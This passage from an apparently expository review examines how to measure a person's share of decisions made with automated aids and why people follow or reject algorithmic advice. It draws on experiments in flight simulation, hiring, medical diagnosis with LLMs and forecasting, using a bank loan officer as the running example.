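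The person's contribution also depends on how her priorities differ from the system's. If the bank has set the system to recommend refusal at a very low threshold of risk, and the loan officer wants to avoid losing good customers, she should often overrule it, even if it is much better than she is at spotting defaults. In one of the calculations, a large enough difference in thresholds raised the person's share from under 10% to 40–50%.

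The person's share approaches 1 if the system becomes useless, but not if the person becomes perfect, although Douer and Meyer state that it does so whenever the person's ability grows relative to the system's. For example, suppose a worker who never makes a mistake sorts items of which 40% are defective, with an aid that is right 87% of the time. She doesn't need the aid, but it agrees with her so often that her share works out at only about 0.55. In their proof, Douer and Meyer assume that advice a person doesn't need is unrelated to her decisions, which confuses agreement with influence, as in the case of the officer who never looks.

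Douer and Meyer apply their model mainly to autonomous weapons. In the model, an operator who must authorise each attack contributes the same share as one who can only veto it, if there is no time pressure, because both combine the same information to reach the same choice. If the weapon's classifications are much better than the operator's, both shares are close to zero. They conclude that requiring a human "in the loop" does not by itself give that human a meaningful role.

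### Felt and measured contribution

The predictions assume a perfectly rational person. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested real ones in two laboratory experiments. (The formula printed there has a slip: the numerator should be the joint entropy of decision and recommendation minus the entropy of the recommendation, as in the 2018 paper.)

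In the first experiment, 60 students played quality-control workers. In each trial, they saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of shorter, intact items or a group of longer, defective ones. An automated aid showed its own classification with a red or green light. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. For half the students, the lengths of the two groups overlapped heavily, which gave them a sensitivity of 1, while the other half had a sensitivity of 2.3. Everyone did 100 trials with a poor aid (sensitivity 1) and 100 with a good one (sensitivity 2.3). The first 50 trials with each aid were mainly for practice.

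The researchers computed each student's share from the actual choices. They also asked the students how much they had used the aid's indications, whether they had relied on them more than on their own ability, and whether they could have done as well without the aid. Douer and Meyer call the combined answer "subjective responsibility", but the questions are about contribution, not who should answer for mistakes, so the table calls it felt contribution. The last two rows come from the second experiment, in which 30 students with low sensitivity used two good aids with different thresholds.

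| Student | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor | Good, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor | Good, different priorities | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The measured shares rose and fell with the predicted ones, with one large exception in both experiments. Poor judges with a good aid should have left nearly everything to it, but they contributed more than three times the predicted share. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, lower than the aid's own 2.3, so they would have made fewer mistakes by ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Douer and Meyer attribute the excess contribution to students overestimating their own ability.

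The aid with different priorities caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of intact ones. About half of its red lights were false alarms, but its green lights were right 99% of the time. Students contributed much more when using this aid, as the model predicts. They handled the red lights almost ideally but kept second-guessing the green ones, which they should nearly always have accepted.

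In Douer and Meyer's experiments, students who contributed more tended to say so, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six averages. This doesn't establish the researchers' stronger conclusion that students judged their own contribution "quite accurately". A 1–7 rating and a percentage share have no common unit, so the researchers normalised both before comparing them, which removed the information that would show whether students generally over- or underestimated their contribution. They report that the normalised averages were identical in the second experiment, but it had only two conditions, and the usual ways of normalising a pair of averages make them identical whenever the ratings and shares change in the same direction.

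Converting the ratings to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%, puts felt contribution 12 to 32 percentage points below the measured share in all six rows. This gap isn't good evidence of modesty, because a student who departed from the aid one time in ten could have a measured share of nearly half, and few people would say they had contributed that much. The experiments show that people notice when an aid leaves them less to do, but not whether they give themselves too much or too little credit overall.

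The experiments also suggest how people judge their own contribution. In a mediation analysis, the students' opinion of the aid's quality explained more of how much they felt they had contributed than their measured share did. In the second experiment, that opinion accounted for about three quarters of the indirect effect. People seem to infer that a good system must have contributed most, instead of recalling how often they departed from it. As in the writing experiment by Rose and colleagues, mediation cannot establish the cause, and here the opinions also came from the same questionnaire as the ratings they are meant to explain. If the finding holds, a bank could make its officer feel less involved by telling her that the system is excellent, even if she overrides it as often as before.

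The students, mostly engineering undergraduates in Israel, learned after every trial whether they had been right. A loan officer learns about a default months later, and almost never finds out whether an applicant she refused would have repaid, so she has much less chance to discover how good she and the system are.

### Judging somebody else's part

The students also rated whether "a human remains responsible for the classification process" when using each aid. These ratings were higher than those for their own contribution. With the good aid, the poor judges averaged 4.3 for another person and 2.5 for themselves. After normalising the ratings again, Douer and Meyer conclude that students rated others much as they rated themselves, whereas an earlier summary of the same research had reported a tendency to attribute more responsibility to another person. The two questions differ too much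 to settle which is right, because a student can consistently believe that she contributed little and that a quality inspector remains responsible for inspecting. In *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2020), Douer and Meyer made the comparison using pairs of participants, one of whom performed the task as the "actor", because people who work with a system may perceive responsibility differently from those who watch.

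*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a case from an Israeli dairy that clearly shows the gap. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors indicates that a full tank is empty. The operator can climb up and look, but this takes 15 minutes and costs the factory about 750 shekels in lost production. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels.

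False alarms are so rare that an alert is right 99.975% of the time. The operators estimate that they are right 90% of the time when they judge from memory whether a tank is full. After an alert, even if the operator believes the tank is full, the chance that it is full is only about 0.2%. Flushing then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for going to look. The best policy is therefore always to obey the alert, which makes the operator's predicted share zero.

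Douer and colleagues asked five people at the dairy to judge an invented case in which an operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker held him largely or fully responsible. The researchers regard this as a bias against operators who rightly trust automation. The result is more an illustration than a finding, because the study had only one person in each job and used a single case with a costly ending.

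The calculation also leaves out a valid point from the four critics. The operator in the scenario could have called the supervisor, who had filled that tank half an hour earlier. A call would have taken far less time than 15 minutes on a ladder. The model included only two options, flushing or climbing, and was used to find the best policy over months of alerts, so it could not show whether he should have hesitated over this one.

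### One decision at a time

A disciplinary hearing or a court usually examines a single decision. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that the average share does not apply to a single decision, and they offer two other measures for cases in which the person made the final choice.

One measure is how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. For a loan officer, for example, calculating it takes three estimates of the chance that an applicant will default: one from the system's output alone, one from the officer's own assessment alone, and one that combines both in the best possible way. The closer the combined estimate is to her own, the larger her share of the information. The other measure is how reasonable her choice was, based on how its expected payoff compares with that of the best option she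 had.

Their numerical example can be applied to the bank with little change. One applicant in five defaults. The system flags an application, and the flag alone would put the chance of default at 72%, but the officer's reading of the file alone would put it at 1%. Combining the two gives 8%. She approves the loan and the applicant defaults. Her share of the information is 79%, yet her decision was fully reasonable, since approving such applications is profitable on average even though 8% of them default.

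This approach deals better with careful agreement. If two officers both press "confirm", one who never opened the file contributes no information of her own, so her share is zero, while one who read it and found independent grounds for the same conclusion has a positive share. The approach is hard to apply in practice because banks record what officers decide but seldom how likely they thought a default was. The calculation also assumes that the officer combined the evidence perfectly, so it gives what her reading should have contributed, which may differ from what it actually contributed.

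Another weakness of the reasonableness score is that it depends on the units of the payoffs, because it compares their exponentials. An option whose payoff is 0.25 points below the best one scores 0.78. If the analyst measures the same payoffs in units a tenth of the size, the shortfall becomes 2.5 and the score drops to 0.08. An auditor would have to set the units before looking at any case.

An older measure, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, is based on how close a person's choice came to deciding the outcome. It gives a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for the choice to be decisive. If a committee of three decides by majority vote and all three refuse a loan, one other member would have had to vote differently before any single vote mattered, so each member's responsibility is 1/2. The loan officer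 has the final say, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1 for every refusal, including the forty files she never opened. Under the entropy measure, her share of those forty is 0. Douer and Meyer object that the older measure is deterministic and needs a known set of actions, which makes it unsuitable for designing systems. The two results are compatible, though, because she could have changed any of the forty refusals but changed none.

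Douer and Meyer acknowledge that their model ignores the time a decision takes and requires that neither the person nor the system change while the data are collected. They suggest waiting until any learning has levelled off, or recalculating at intervals. The requirement is hard for a bank to meet, because it may update its model every few months and its officers learn, tire and adapt to each version. Saad and Meyer's *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* extends the approach to decisions whose conditions change over time.

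## Why do people follow wrong advice, and does holding them responsible help?

The students in Douer and Meyer's experiments overruled a good aid too often. Cockpit researchers have worried more about the opposite mistake, a pilot acting on an automated warning without checking it, or relaxing because no warning has come. They call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself.

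Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission. A person makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong cue despite having access to information that contradicts it. For example, the loan officer might refuse a sound firm on the system's recommendation, even though the file in front of her shows that the bad credit record belongs to someone else. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem, such as a forged invoice in a loan application she approves, because the system did not flag it.

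### A wrong prompt beside a working gauge

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer to prompt them. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), this was the first such direct comparison. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

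The 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, the task that needed the most constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and other buttons when gauges moved into the red. Half the students had only the map and the gauges. The rest also had a monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and that the map and gauges were always right.

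Each student faced 100 events. On six of them the aid gave no alert, and on six others it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events without an alert, while students who worked without the aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one person followed none.

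Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. A loan officer may likewise sincerely believe that she never refuses anyone on the score alone, and still do so.

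### Errors removed and errors added

Someone who follows advice that is usually right will sometimes follow wrong advice, and this alone does not make her biased. The dairy operator who obeyed a false alert, for example, was following the cheapest policy in the researchers' model. We need to count the errors a system prevents as well as the errors it causes to judge how well people use it. We can do this for the flight experiment with Skitka's figures. The table gives average errors per student, and the zero follows from the other figures.

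| What the aid did | Events | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 16.2 | 5.0 | −11.2 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | +2.3 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 0 | 3.9 | +3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 16.3 | 11.3 | −5.0 |

The aid removed about eleven errors and added about six, so the students who had it did better overall. Skitka and colleagues nonetheless write in their abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it. These figures support that claim only for the twelve events on which the aid failed.

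The scoring probably undercounts errors on the six silent events. Pressing the wrong button counted as an error on the 88 ordinary events, but on the silent ones the researchers counted an omission only if the student pressed nothing. This may be why students without the aid scored 97% on the silent events and only 82% on the ordinary ones, though nothing on their screens distinguished the two.

If the students had kept the same habits with a less reliable aid, its benefit would have disappeared once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation counts all errors equally, although missing an engine fire is far worse than missing a marker on a map.

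The students' errors still look like bias, because the students could have had the benefit of the aid without most of the harm. A perfectly reliable gauge was on the same screen. A student who let the aid draw her attention to an event, then looked at the gauge before pressing anything, would have kept the eleven correct answers and avoided the errors of commission. In the model, the dairy operator could check only by making a 15-minute climb. Whether the loan officer is more like the students or the operator depends on whether she could detect a bad recommendation from the file, and how long that would take.

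### Why people stop checking

People may follow wrong advice to save effort. Reading one instruction takes less work than reading four gauges, and Skitka told Aviation Today that "people like to take short cuts". In the flight experiment, however, students with the aid reported as much effort as those without it and found the task just as difficult. They also didn't track the target better, as they might have if the aid had freed some attention. This doesn't rule out saved effort, because the students were asked how hard they had tried to track and respond faster, not how hard they had tried to check the aid.

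People may also believe that the computer is more reliable than they are, which Skitka compares to deferring to an authority. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions. But students on average underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. All of them remembered that the gauges were accurate, so they can hardly have thought the aid more reliable than the gauges, but they may have thought it more reliable than their own reading of the gauges while they were busy steering.

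Students who gave higher estimates of the aid's failure rate tended to make fewer errors. (The summary in the NASA report mistakenly gives the opposite relation.) Distrust may have made these students check the gauges more. But students who check the gauges also discover more of the aid's failures, so the checking could instead have caused the distrust.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain these errors mainly in terms of attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever the automation seems to be handling, particularly if it has long been reliable. This explains omissions well, because a person who isn't watching a gauge won't see it enter the red zone. It can also explain commissions, since someone may look straight at the evidence without taking it in. On this view, a log of which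 files the loan officer opened cannot prove that she examined them. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that experts are as susceptible as novices, and that simple instructions do not prevent the problem.

A fourth explanation is diffusion of responsibility, and it bears most directly on ownership. People clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which people working in threes made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. If people treat a computer as another member of the team, they may feel less responsible for the task and try less hard. In the flight experiment, students who agreed that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map markers made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions.

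These are the study's highest correlations for commission errors, but the wording of the questions makes them hard to interpret. A student could agree because she had left the monitoring to the aid, and still feel just as answerable for a missed event. The correlations would then mean only that people who left the monitoring to the aid made the errors one would expect.

A second experiment in the NASA report, with 144 students, compared those who flew alone with those who had a human co-pilot to help them monitor. The co-pilot made no difference to either kind of error. If responsibility spreads across a team, each person should have watched less carefully, but two people also have more chances to notice a problem. These effects could have cancelled out, so the result does not show whether responsibility spread.

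### Accountable for what?

If people follow wrong advice because they feel less responsible, making them responsible should help. It should help less if they are already trying hard and have too much to watch. Early evidence from aviation was mixed. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that students and pilots who felt accountable verified the automation more and made fewer errors. However, conscientious people might both feel accountable and check their instruments, so this does not establish that accountability caused the checking. *Automation Bias* (1998), by the same group, reported an experiment that imposed accountability on professional pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots may already feel so accountable for a flight that an experimenter can add little.

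Students were easier to influence. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again used the simulated flights, and made students accountable for different parts of the work. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for responding quickly, or for keeping the symbol on its target, did not reduce these errors. People who are held accountable seem to put their effort into whatever they expect others to examine. A bank that assesses its officers on files completed per hour also holds them accountable, but gives them no reason to question a recommendation.

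*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more identification errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountability therefore seems able to protect people from the effects of a less reliable aid, at least in a short visual task.

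Merely telling people that they must check is less effective. In Skitka's experiment with co-pilots, some students were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. Half also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither the duty nor the reminder reduced errors. Only explaining that people tend to rely too much on such aids, and describing the two kinds of error, helped. Students given this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among those told only that they could verify. They still missed as many events as everyone else when the aid was silent, perhaps because silence, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to check.

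Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested both approaches in a task much closer to the loan officer's. Their 93 participants, most of them psychology students, played human-resources managers and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard showed an AI system's rating of each applicant's suitability. The researchers had built three mistakes into the ratings for each job: two applicants were overrated despite lacking an essential requirement, and one was underrated because the system did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' own pages.

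All participants read how the dashboard worked. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. Another group read that European data protection law does not allow a purely automated decision, that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that they were responsible for the selection. This group also expected to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

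| Average per participant | Basic information (28 people) | Warned of errors (33) | Told they were responsible (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I checked because I felt responsible", in short (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
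| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking. Participants who received it opened more of the pages with details of education, abilities and personality in the first task, and spent longer on the transcripts in the second. But in the first task they spent only about half as long as the basic group on the applicants' overview pages. Telling people they were responsible had no detectable effect on checking. Neither message improved participants' choices, but every group already picked more than four suitable applicants out of five, so there was little room for improvement.

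Participants who opened more of the applicants' pages, and stayed on them longer, made better choices, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. This is some evidence that checking helps, although people who are more careful in general would also both check more and choose better. The warned group's higher rating of its own decisions is harder to trust, because two of the four questions behind it asked whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked.

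The first row of the table is doubtful evidence that the responsibility message raised felt responsibility, although Kupfer and colleagues conclude that it did. The full question was whether participants had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible "due to the GDPR", the European law. Only one group had read about that law, so its members may simply have remembered their instructions.

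To explain why the message did not increase checking, the researchers cite earlier findings that people perform better when they are responsible for how they decide than when they are responsible for the outcome. But the group that received the message expected questions about its reasoning, which is largely a matter of how people decide. The researchers also suggest, more plausibly, that the control group may have felt responsible too, because participants in experiments generally expect to be evaluated. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between groups of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so responsibility may still have a modest effect on checking.

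A bank that adds "you are responsible for this decision" to the loan officer's screen is therefore doing something close to what failed in *Check the box!*. In the flight simulator, where accountability did work, the students expected to answer for specific results. Even then, accountability can only make people check recommendations, and someone who checks carefully but lacks the knowledge to recognise a bad one will still follow it.

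### Planted errors in language-model advice

A gauge in the red zone has one meaning, and a student could read it in seconds. Large language models give advice in fluent prose on questions where the user may have no gauge to check. Researchers plant errors in this advice to find out how people respond when it is wrong.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial ran from June to August 2025 with physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). About 70% did. For one randomly chosen group, the advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and this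 group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The newsletter AI-Rx reports averages of 73.3% with flawed advice and 84.9% with error-free advice, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. It also reports a reduction of 14 points, which doesn't match those averages and may come from a statistically adjusted comparison. The advice was flawed in only three of the six cases, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points. The physicians with flawed advice also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often, by 18.3 points.

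These physicians had training, expertise and complete freedom to ignore the model, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial measured how much worse they did with flawed advice than with good advice. It had no comparison group working without AI, as half the students did in the flight simulator, so its results don't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice.

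Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* included such a comparison. It introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's output with "minimal scrutiny", so that the output overrides both intuition and deliberation. The underlying theory adds a third kind of thinking to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two. System 1 is fast and intuitive, System 2 is slow and deliberate, and System 3 is the reasoning that an AI system does outside the user's head. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports Shaw and Nave's claim that System 3 now influences decisions as much as the other two.

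Their three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in all, used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost $11 together and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen, many people first think the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge identifies as ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and they did so on more than half the trials. Hidden prompts determined at random whether its answer was right or wrong.

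In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the unaided level when the assistant was right and fell 15 points below it when the assistant was wrong. Their reported effect size implies that people solved roughly 45% of the problems on their own, 70% with right advice and 30% with wrong advice. Using the assistant also made participants more confident, even after its errors. An officer in this position could not rely on her own doubts to recognize when a recommendation needed checking.

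On these figures, an assistant that was right more than about three times in eight would raise average accuracy. That threshold is much lower than the flight simulator's four in five, mainly because people find these puzzles hard and have more to gain from help. "Surrender" is a harsh word for much of this behaviour, because someone who would get more than half the answers wrong alone has good reason to follow an assistant she believes is usually right. The 15-point drop is harder to defend, because it means people gave wrong answers to problems they would otherwise have solved.

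It is less clear that cognitive surrender is new. The participants acted on wrong advice that their own reasoning could have contradicted, much like errors of commission in the cockpit. One difference is that nobody told them the right answer was already on the screen, so they had to solve the problem themselves to check the advice. Participants followed the assistant more if they trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, or scored lower on tests of solving unfamiliar problems. Shaw and Nave did not assign these traits, so any of them could be a proxy for something else, such as knowing that one is bad at puzzles.

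In the second experiment, time pressure lowered accuracy overall, but people still did better with right advice and worse with wrong advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the third experiment tested a remedy in which half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. That improvement is larger than any instruction achieved in *Check the box!*, but they still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

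People received the bonus and the feedback together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The bonus gave them a reason to check, and the feedback showed them that the assistant made mistakes. The feedback resembles the warning in *Check the box!* but is more convincing, because those mistakes had just misled them. Neither the bonus nor the feedback is accountability in the strict sense, since nobody had to justify an answer to anyone.

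An employer could easily copy the bonus, but immediate feedback is harder to supply because somebody must already know the right answer, and in lending or recruitment nobody does. To get around this, Kupfer and colleagues propose planting errors in the system and pointing them out whenever users overlook them. The loan officer would then sometimes learn within minutes that she had confirmed a bad recommendation, but the bank would have to keep the planted files from reaching real applicants.

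## Do people take or refuse algorithmic advice to keep or shed responsibility?

A loan officer may confirm a bad recommendation without checking it because she wants to save effort, trusts the system, or wants to put part of the blame on the system if the decision turns out badly. Her colleague might overrule good recommendations because he wants his decisions to remain his own. A record of who followed which advice can't show these motives, because officers who accept advice to avoid blame make the same choice as those who accept it because they think it is good.

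### How far people move towards advice

The standard experiment on advice has three steps. A participant makes an estimate, sees an estimate from an adviser, and then gives a final estimate. Because she commits herself before seeing the advice, researchers know roughly what she would have decided alone. They then calculate how far she moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

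Suppose a woman guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds. An adviser says 163, and she changes her answer to 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds between her guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.45. It would be 0 if she had kept her first guess and 1 if she had adopted the advice. Researchers usually count moving away from the advice as 0 and overshooting it as 1.

According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), people who receive advice from one randomly chosen person would generally do best to move their estimate about halfway toward it, but on average they move only 30–35% of the way. Because people give too little weight to advice in general, a participant who largely ignores an algorithm may have no objection to algorithms. To find out, researchers need to compare the participant's responses to the same advice from an algorithm and from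 a person.

An average weight can hide large differences between people. A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the group copied it and the other half ignored it. The measure also requires numerical estimates, so it suits forecasting the chance of default better than deciding whether to approve a loan.

### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Researchers also use the terms for choices between an algorithm and a person, which provide the best-known evidence of aversion.

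Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as admissions officers and use application details to forecast how well real business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details. Before the forecasts that counted, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts and learned how accurate each had been. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and learned how accurate their own had been, some did both, and some did neither. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

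The model forecast better than the participants. The 361 people in the first experiment would have earned an average of $1.78 by relying on it and $1.38 by relying on themselves. But those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, and in most of the experiments this was true even of people who had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people with no experience of either forecaster and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people with no experience and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that was not statistically significant.

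Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In another experiment, participants ranked American states by their number of departing air passengers. Those with no experience expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. They also expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people typically got about 2. Choosing a human forecaster over the model was still a mistake, because people's errors were nearly twice as large.

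A wish to keep one's own decisions does not seem to fully explain these choices. When Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the admissions experiment with a choice between the model and another participant's forecasts, people who had seen the model perform still tended to abandon it, even though they had no decision of their own to protect. More people chose the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own, which suggests that something about the self adds to the aversion, although the comparison is between separate experiments.

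Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference in experiments where nobody saw the adviser make mistakes. Everyone received the same number as advice on a given question, but some participants read that it came from people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true in the first three experiments, because the number was an average of many people's estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

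| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight of advice from people | Weight of advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart positions of pop songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much someone would like a potential date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

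When a further 52 participants could choose their adviser, 75% chose the algorithm. A group of 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision-making, had wrongly predicted on average that people in the dating experiment would give more weight to the human advice.

The labels may have made the algorithm's advice seem more accurate, so "appreciation" here need not mean that people liked algorithms. In the last row of the table, the human adviser was one anonymous participant, and a sensible person might expect almost any algorithm to do better. This explanation is less convincing for the first three rows, where the human advice came from a group, but people may still have imagined that the algorithm used better information.

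### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the control groups of the 2015 experiments, where nobody had seen the model's mistakes, participants chose the model more often than the human forecaster. The loan officer does see the system's mistakes, but mostly when approved loans go bad, so experience could make her distrust its approvals but not its refusals.

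People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people, who chose between the model and either their own forecast or another participant's. The preference for the model was weaker when the alternative was their own forecast. Participants chose before seeing the details of the state or making an estimate, so they can't have been attached to a particular number. They may have been too confident in their own ability, as the researchers suggest, or they may have wanted to make the forecast themselves. The choice alone can't separate these explanations.

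National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. This could reflect pride in their skill, but discounting advice may serve experts well in other work, where they often know things that an algorithm doesn't.

The task explains much of the remaining disagreement, according to a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies by Xin Qin and colleagues in *Psychological Bulletin*. People tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and don't think the task requires attention to someone's individual circumstances. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a person. In the dating experiment, the human advisers were 48 strangers who knew no more about the people involved than the algorithm did, so the result may not be an exception, even though predicting attraction ought to require personal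 knowledge.

People may also read more certainty into a machine's answers than into a person's. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had participants watch another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a hidden pattern. The same statistical rules generated the accuracy and speed of both, yet participants thought the robot was more confident. The difference shrank when the task was to recognise emotions, and a further experiment traced the difference to people's prior beliefs about each agent's ability. An officer might therefore follow a system because it seems confident, without thinking about blame.

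### A small say in the result

If people refuse algorithmic advice to keep control, giving them some control should make them more willing to accept it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with forecasts of pupils' mathematics scores and of airline rankings. Participants chose between using their own forecasts and using a model's. Some could not change the model's forecasts, while others could change them within limits.

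| Forecasting task | Chose the model when its forecasts were final | Chose the model when they could change its forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, 288 people | 32% | 76% (each by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any 10 of the 20) |
| Airline ranks, 1,040 people | 47% | 75% (each by up to 5 ranks); 77% (any 10 of the 20) |
| Test scores, 816 people | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |

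The last row is the most surprising, because the right to move a forecast by two percentiles attracted almost as many people as the right to move it by ten. Participants who could move each forecast by up to two percentiles moved it by only 1.33 on average.

People may have wanted to make large changes to the model's forecasts to improve their accuracy. In the 2015 experiments, participants generally thought that people were better than a model at learning from mistakes and at finding underrated candidates. But accuracy is a poor reason to choose a model just because its forecasts can be adjusted by two percentiles. Participants knew that the model's forecasts of test scores were wrong by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Even perfect two-percentile adjustments could have reduced that error only to 15.5, which falls in the same pay band.

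The procedure may also explain why participants preferred the adjustable model. In all three experiments, those who chose the unchangeable model still had to enter 20 forecasts of their own, even though these did not count. Those who could adjust the model did work that affected the result. Participants may have cared less about control than about not wasting their effort. The wording may have contributed as well, since the fixed option was to use "only" the model's estimates, while the adjustable one allowed changes "if need be" and sounded like a compromise.

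In a fourth experiment, people who could only look at the model's forecasts were less satisfied with the process than people who could change them, though boredom might explain some of the difference. After participants learned how large the errors had been, satisfaction fell significantly only among those who could not make changes. People who mainly wanted to shed responsibility should have preferred the fixed forecasts, because they had no part in those errors. The result suggests that people would rather have some influence over an imperfect forecast, at least when only their own bonus is at stake.

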